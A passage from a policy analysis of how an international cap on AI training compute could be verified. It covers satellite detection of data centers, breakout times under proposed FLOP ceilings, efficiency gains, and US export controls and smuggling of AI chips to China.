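Most estimates are less precise. Epoch thinks four out of five are within a factor of 1.4 of the true power. Its analysts once mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for the building. They also have to guess the type of chip, usually from what the owner was buying a few months earlier, which adds to the error in any compute estimate. *Data Centers 2026*, from the industry newsletter Data Center Richness, reports that Epoch expected New Carlisle to be the first campus to reach a gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it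 fourth.

The American, British, German and French attachés in Tokyo had done no better with the Yamato, underestimating it by about a third or more. R Street's claim is therefore wrong about measuring large sites. Outside analysts with commercial photographs can measure a data center about as well as naval officers could measure a battleship, and governments have better satellites than the ones Epoch hires. But other analysts may have trouble repeating the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch publishes its method without detailing how to analyze the images.

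### How detection depends on size

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate which sizes of data center searchers could find. If nobody is trying to hide the site, they consider detection mostly possible at 10,000 H100-equivalents, which need about 10 MW. Such a site could fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters but would need large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so this equipment stands out on a small building.

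The cooling equipment at a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents resembles that of a hospital or a hotel, while at a site with 100 it resembles an ordinary air conditioner. Nothing outside the smaller site distinguishes it from other buildings.

The 10 MW limit comes from a small test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who in 2025 wrote a program that classifies satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four misses are weak evidence that it can't find small sites, since a program that finds half of them would miss all four about 6 percent of the time. The sample also had no data centers between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies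 may be able to find smaller sites.

The conversion from megawatts to chips assumes about 1,000 H100-equivalents per MW, a ratio that will soon be out of date. At the ratio Epoch expects for Omaha in 2028, a 10 MW site would hold almost 23,000 H100-equivalents. The building would look the same in satellite images, but the computing capacity of the largest cluster below the detection limit would have more than doubled.

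The reported test results do not address false alarms. Suppose a country has 100,000 buildings of a suitable size, one of which is an undeclared data center, and a program wrongly flags one building in 200. It would produce about 500 false alarms, so retaliating on the basis of the images alone would nearly always punish the wrong owner. Electricity records could narrow the list, because computing equipment draws power steadily day and night. But so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and the United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. If one in 50 of the wrongly flagged buildings also had a suspiciously steady load, inspectors would have about ten other sites to visit along with the undeclared data center. They could manage that many visits if the host government let them in and shared its utility records.

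All of these estimates assume that the owner is not hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think searchers could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the larger size difficult to conceal. They put the number of unaccounted-for chips at around a million and suggest this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That bound is too high to be reassuring, since a million H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month.

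Searching for hidden data centers would matter less after the first years of a treaty. If inspectors tracked every new chip into a monitored building, only chips from before the treaty could be missing, and those would become outdated.

### Breakout time for compute

For compute, breakout time is the forbidden number of operations divided by the combined speed of the available chips. Running at 40 percent of 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 10,000 H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 3 days. The table gives breakout times for other cluster sizes.

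| H100s | Can outsiders find an unhidden site? | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | no | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | seldom | 1 month | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | mostly | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | yes | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

All the times would be about half as long in 8-bit arithmetic.

The ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP that Miotti and Aguirre propose is the easiest run limit to police. A party that wanted to break it within a year would need roughly 80,000 H100s, and a site that large is easy to spot. Epoch AI says the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Free satellite images show when crews clear the ground, so the other parties would have months of warning before the first chip was running at a new site.

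Scher and colleagues propose a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is much harder to police from outside. A thousand H100s would pass it in a month, and satellites cannot reliably pick out a site that small. The proposal would also ban keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. Satellites could not detect a group of chips just over that threshold, so enforcement would depend on sales records, informants and inspections. The plan therefore has governments register existing chips, move them into monitored buildings and track new ones, and the ceiling would be about as strong as that register.

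Speed limits fall between the two. Miotti's limit, equal to about 10,000 H100s, is at the edge of what the satellite test could detect, while Aguirre's is ten times higher and easily detectable. Both proposals would require a license at lower speeds, equal to about 100 and 1,000 H100s, which are too low for the test to detect.

Satellites do not help with declared sites, which already have the chips. If a single run could use all of Colossus 2 at 40 percent of its peak, it would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 minutes and 10²⁷ in less than three weeks. Large enrichment plants pose the same problem. No inspector could respond in 28 minutes, so a low ceiling at a data center this large requires either monitoring equipment that can stop the chips by itself or a rule that keeps part of the site switched off.

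A cap on chip production would be easier to police than any of these. Inspectors would not need to know what a chip was doing, and any breach would require a factory that takes years to build.

### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. A common estimate of the yearly gain is about threefold, a later one is about sixfold, and the highest are 16-fold to 60-fold. The table shows how each would affect a fixed ceiling after three years. The last two columns give the ceiling that would then be as strict as 10²⁷ FLOP is today, and how long 10,000 H100s would need to reach that lower ceiling.

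| Gain per year | Gain after three years | 10²⁴ FLOP would then achieve what today takes | Ceiling as strict as 10²⁷ today | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 27× | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 months |
| 6× | 216× | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 13 days |
| 16× | 4,096× | 4.1 × 10²⁷ | 2.4 × 10²³ | 17 hours |
| 60× | 216,000× | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 19 minutes |

Even at the lowest rate of efficiency gains, the loosest of the proposed ceilings would need to fall to a level that a cluster at the limit of detection could pass in a few months. If efficiency tripled each year for three years, a pace naval designers never approached, the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored could match what 10²⁴ FLOP achieves today in 67 days instead of about five years.

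The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The threefold figure comes from tests of how well models predict text. From these tests, a group that included Epoch researchers found in 2024 that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, with a margin of five to 14 months. Over three years, that range implies an efficiency gain of between 6-fold and almost 150-fold.

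The higher figures compare models by their scores on tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge, and the highest describe how little compute later developers need to reproduce what a leader has done. These developers often train on the output of a larger model, and their totals leave out the compute used to train that model. A treaty that stopped the largest runs would leave them no new leaders to copy, so 60-fold is probably too high for a world with a cap. Even at the lower rates, a few years of gains would still be a serious problem.

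These gains come from research on better training methods, which Scher and colleagues would have governments restrict, enforcing the ban through interviews and whistleblowers. R Street's second argument is a good one here, because research has no standard unit of measurement and much of it needs little more than a few chips and some talented people. Without such a ban, the parties would have to lower the ceiling on a schedule, as the Montreal Protocol's members did with CFCs. If the gains are threefold each year, the parties would have to cut the ceiling by two-thirds annually to keep it equally strict. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the ceiling falls, because small sites are hard to tell from ordinary buildings.

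### Several sites, and compute after training

Large training runs can be split across several sites. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across multiple data centers. With training methods that need little communication between machines, ten sites with 1,000 H100s each could in principle do the work of one site with 10,000, though somewhat more slowly, and analysts might not recognize any of the ten in satellite images.

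A treaty that sets a limit per site would have to say when several sites count as one. Epoch treats buildings as a single data center if they are less than about 10 kilometers apart and share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. A rule based on distance would miss a training run spread across a continent, while a rule based on network links would cover it but require inspectors to see the cables or the traffic. A register of chips avoids the question because it counts chips regardless of where they are.

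The reverse mistake is also possible. Epoch AI notes that a site may divide its chips among many jobs, so a site with enough chips for a forbidden run may never carry one out.

Developers also use more compute after the main training run than they did a few years ago. Some of it goes into post-training, which Scher and colleagues' separate ceiling would cover, but a developer could exceed that ceiling over several rounds unless the treaty added them together. Inference also uses more compute, because many recent models work through a problem at length before they answer. This lets them solve harder problems without further training, and a limit on training runs would not restrict that improvement.

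A limit on the size of training runs does not restrict how many copies of a model are run afterward, and a rough calculation shows how large that number can be. By a common rule of thumb, training takes 6 operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) of text, and a balanced run uses 20 tokens per weight, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP produces a model with about 90 billion weights. Running the model takes 2 operations per weight for each token, or about 1.8 × 10¹¹ operations per token. If 10,000 H100s achieve 10 percent of their peak speed at this work, they can produce about 5.6 million tokens a second, enough for some 110,000 copies writing 50 tokens a second each. The chips that trained the model in three days could therefore run that many copies for years without exceeding the limit.

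A cap on the total stock of chips would restrict inference too, but it would also affect many companies that are not trying to build frontier systems. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably had less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran smaller companies' models, scientific software and the systems that choose which advertisements and posts people see.

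## Enforcement data: export controls on AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has required a license for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, including many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. These export controls are the closest existing test of a compute cap. American officials have to define which chips count, find out where they go after sale, and deal with buyers who want more than the rules allow.

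Export controls differ from a cap mainly in that the American government imposes them and the Chinese government never agreed to them. A Chinese company that obtains banned chips breaks American law but not a commitment by its own government, which has no reason to help American officials find the chips. Under a treaty, China could admit inspectors and would have something to lose by cheating. Enforcement data therefore cannot show how well a government would keep a limit it had signed. They also leave out undetected breaches.

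### Which chips count

American regulators rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations a second × number of bits in the arithmetic

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. In 16-bit arithmetic it performs half as many operations on numbers twice as long, so its TPP is the same. A treaty could avoid most of the problems with number formats by using TPP as its unit.

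The definition has covered data-center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more since 2023, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). It also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance per square millimeter of silicon is high enough. Without that second test, a buyer could have combined many small chips to match one restricted chip. A further tier of controls began at a TPP of 2,400.

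Nvidia then designed a chip for Chinese buyers, the H20, with a TPP of 2,368. The limit did not cover memory speed, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's, which made it good at running trained models. Navies had similarly built cruisers right at the 10,000-ton limit.

### Two attempts at a quota

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 is the closest the United States has come to a compute cap in law. For many countries, officials would have approved chip exports by default up to a national cap, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Small buyers could have received up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. Companies with a worldwide authorization would have had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries.

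The chip makers' trade association, SIA (2025), objected to this "country-by-country quota system" because it covered mainstream products regardless of how buyers used them or how large their clusters were. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so there is no record of whether officials could have enforced the country caps.

The government added a second quota in January 2026, when it began to review sales of some advanced chips to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. A seller's total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of its shipments of that product to American customers (Federal Register, 2026). A company that had shipped 600,000 of a given chip at home could therefore sell 300,000 to China. Like Japan's limit in the naval treaty, this quota is a ratio, but it applies to sales of one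 product rather than to a country's whole stock. It also has no fixed ceiling, because the Chinese allowance grows with American purchases.

### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them in other countries. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule against this that took effect three days later.

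The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply chips to a foreign data center if the supplier knows that the center gives Chinese companies a significant amount of compute. The threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts to 758 H100s or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. At 40 percent of peak speed, 758 H100s would take about 38 days to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would forbid a run, so the American threshold is about as strict as the strictest treaty proposal.

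Several provisions deal with problems that would come up under a cap. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a cluster between buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that the rule also covers chips already installed abroad if the owner later rents them to Chinese companies. If a data center's operator won't identify its customers, BIS presumes that the chip seller knew about the forbidden use. Existing providers have until mid-February 2027 to get a license.

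The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Chips going to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), a December 3 summary by the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, mentions no later amendment. BIS is taking comments until mid-January.

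BIS may not have the legal authority for all of this. It previously advised companies that providing computing capacity was outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It also lobbied for a law that would let it regulate such services. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reported that the House passed that bill in January 2026. BIS now says a 2023 rule already prohibited some of these rentals, which would make past contracts illegal as well.

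### How much compute China rents

The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated in November 2026 that rented foreign compute makes up about a fifth of China's supply, down from its April estimate of more than a third. The drop probably reflects ChinaTalk's new model rather than less renting, since the foreign sites linked to Chinese tenants grew over the same months. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, put the share at 24 percent in October, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. The historian Chris Miller, in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, also gives a fifth, but thinks it could reach a third next year as new data centers open.

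By ChinaTalk's count, which is based partly on Epoch AI's site data, sites in Johor, Malaysia, and on the Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October. About 94 percent of the tracked foreign compute linked to Chinese tenants is at three Johor sites. ChinaTalk's analysts infer who the tenants are and call their numbers "illustrative, not gospel".

They estimate the rented total at roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If that is a fifth of China's supply, the whole supply is about 6 million, of which Chinese owners would hold 4.8 million. Epoch AI attributed only 1.12 million to Chinese owners at the end of 2025. Eleven months of growth and Epoch's exclusion of smuggled chips explain some of the difference, but estimates that differ fourfold are a poor starting point for negotiating a baseline.

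The rented chips are disproportionately important for frontier training because they sit in larger clusters than most Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk estimates that they provide a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models. In ChinaTalk's model, for each tenth of the rented compute that the rule blocks, the growth of China's frontier compute is delayed by a little over a month by the end of 2028. If BIS blocked half of it, the delay would be five to six months. The delay in Chinese models' capabilities would probably be shorter, since developers can learn from models already released.

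A cap on ownership would have the same gap unless it counted rentals. The Montreal Protocol's formula for consumption offers a way to do this:

compute charged to a party = compute it owns + compute it rents from others − compute it rents to others

Every rental would then appear once in some party's total. The November rule does not cover every rental, because it leaves out data centers inside the United States. A Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

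The rule also exempts chips that only run commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a user sees. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a short-video company that is probably ByteDance, according to ChinaTalk. To apply the exemption there, officials would have to know what the chips are computing, which a limit on hardware was supposed to make unnecessary.

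### How many chips go missing

Estimates of smuggled chips are much rougher. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The Chinese government denies that chips are smuggled, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used to say there was "no evidence" of it.

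Criminal cases give a lower bound on smuggling. In December 2025 American prosecutors described one network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At about $31,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips, less than 4 percent of the think tank's median for a single year. Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation, has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, enough for about 240,000 H100-equivalents at the same price. Nobody has publicly established how many of those chips, if any, reached China.

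Sales records have not established where AI chips end up. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation told the Hindustan Times that Singapore accounted for nearly 20 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, although no major AI company has its headquarters there. He takes this as a sign of how much compute in the region serves other countries. But Nvidia has said that many customers receive invoices in Singapore for chips shipped elsewhere. The revenue figure therefore doesn't establish where the chips are, whereas certificates of origin in the coffee trade traveled with the beans.

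According to ChinaTalk, an analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, suggests that six leading models from four Chinese companies bear traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which those companies could only have rented or smuggled. If this new method holds up, outsiders could use it to learn that a developer had used restricted chips without finding the building that housed them, somewhat as air samples exposed the illegal CFC-11. It would not show where the chips were or whether the developer had rented them lawfully, and it works only on models whose output or files outsiders can examine.

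### Enforcement capacity

Export violations carry criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison and civil fines of up to about $370,000 or twice the value of the violation, whichever is greater, according to Mondaq (2026). Whether such fines deter anyone depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a dealer buys chips for $1 million and can resell them illegally for $1.5 million. If officials catch him, he loses the chips and pays a $2 million fine. He would expect to lose money only if the chance of getting caught were above one in seven. If prosecutors reach 4 percent of shipments, a fine of that size will not stop a dealer who thinks he can avoid prison.

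A small licensing office does much of the work. BIS expects about a hundred more applications a year under the new rule, and ChinaTalk reports that its processing times have risen sharply. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centers in Southeast Asia, nearly as much compute as China rents in total, and BIS returned the applications without a decision. The government is also sending new export control officers to American embassies. Mint warns that the rule could prompt a rush to smuggle the chips now in Malaysia into China. Analysts can roughly count the chips while their use is legal, but would lose track of them if they were smuggled.

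Controls at the factory seem to work faster than controls on data centers. The same rule made it harder for chip factories abroad to treat a Chinese company's design as exempt. TSMC and Samsung soon began to pause some shipments to Chinese customers, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites. The two manufacturers could do this within days, while BIS has given an unknown number of data centers 90 days to apply for licenses.

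### Changes of policy

| Date | What the US government did | China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | restricted sales of advanced chips | tighter |
| October 2023 | widened the definition of a covered chip | tighter |
| January 2025 | issued the Diffusion Rule | tighter, on paper |
| May 2025 | announced that it would not enforce that rule | looser |
| December 2025 | approved sales of some advanced chips to China | looser |
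| January 2026 | moved to case-by-case review, with the 50 percent limit | looser |
| November 2026 | restricted rented compute abroad | tighter |

Export controls have no withdrawal clause, so the government that imposed them can drop them without notice, as the United States did twice in 2025. A treaty would make such changes slower and more public, though the United States left the Iran agreement in only a day.

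Officials also disagreed with one another. Miller writes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was among those who resisted tighter rules. His department, which includes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has to enforce the rule. But the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

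Huang resigned in November after revelations about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive, and Fedasiuk thinks the scandal made the government more willing to act when it did. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on November 23 with Trump's backing. ChinaTalk now doubts that Commerce will enforce the rule strictly.

### Checking where a chip is

Regulators could learn more after a sale if they could verify where chips are. In one proposed method, a server at a known location sends a chip a request that only that chip can answer correctly, and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 2 milliseconds, having made a round trip, must come from within 200 kilometers. A server in Singapore could get a reply in that time from a chip in neighboring Johor, but a reply from Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometers away, would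 take at least 26 milliseconds. An owner cannot make a chip appear closer than it is, because replies can be delayed but not sped up. The method fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret key and answers from another machine. If a chip is switched off, regulators learn only that it did not reply.

The Chip Security Act would direct BIS to require location tracking for exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in 2026, and the Senate's annual defense bill contains a version of it. Before any such requirement became law, Nvidia said on November 30 that foreign companies specializing in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*. The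 software covers more than 100,000 processors. Even if each were equal to several H100s, they would be a small part of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025.

Nvidia had lobbied for years against tighter controls, arguing that they give the Chinese market to Huawei. In August 2025 it also argued publicly against building remote shutdown switches or hidden access into chips, because hackers could use them. A tool that only reports a chip's location is easier to justify, especially if the customer runs it, but running it gives the customer more chances to tamper with it.

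China's objection is about who controls the tracking. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in the H20, and pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Chinese officials had reason to worry, since an American register of Chinese data centers could serve as a target list. Iran makes the same complaint about inspections. Under a treaty, the tracking would cover American chips as well, and Chinese engineers could examine the design before their government accepted it. China would also have to add the tracking to Huawei's chips, which no American export rule can require.
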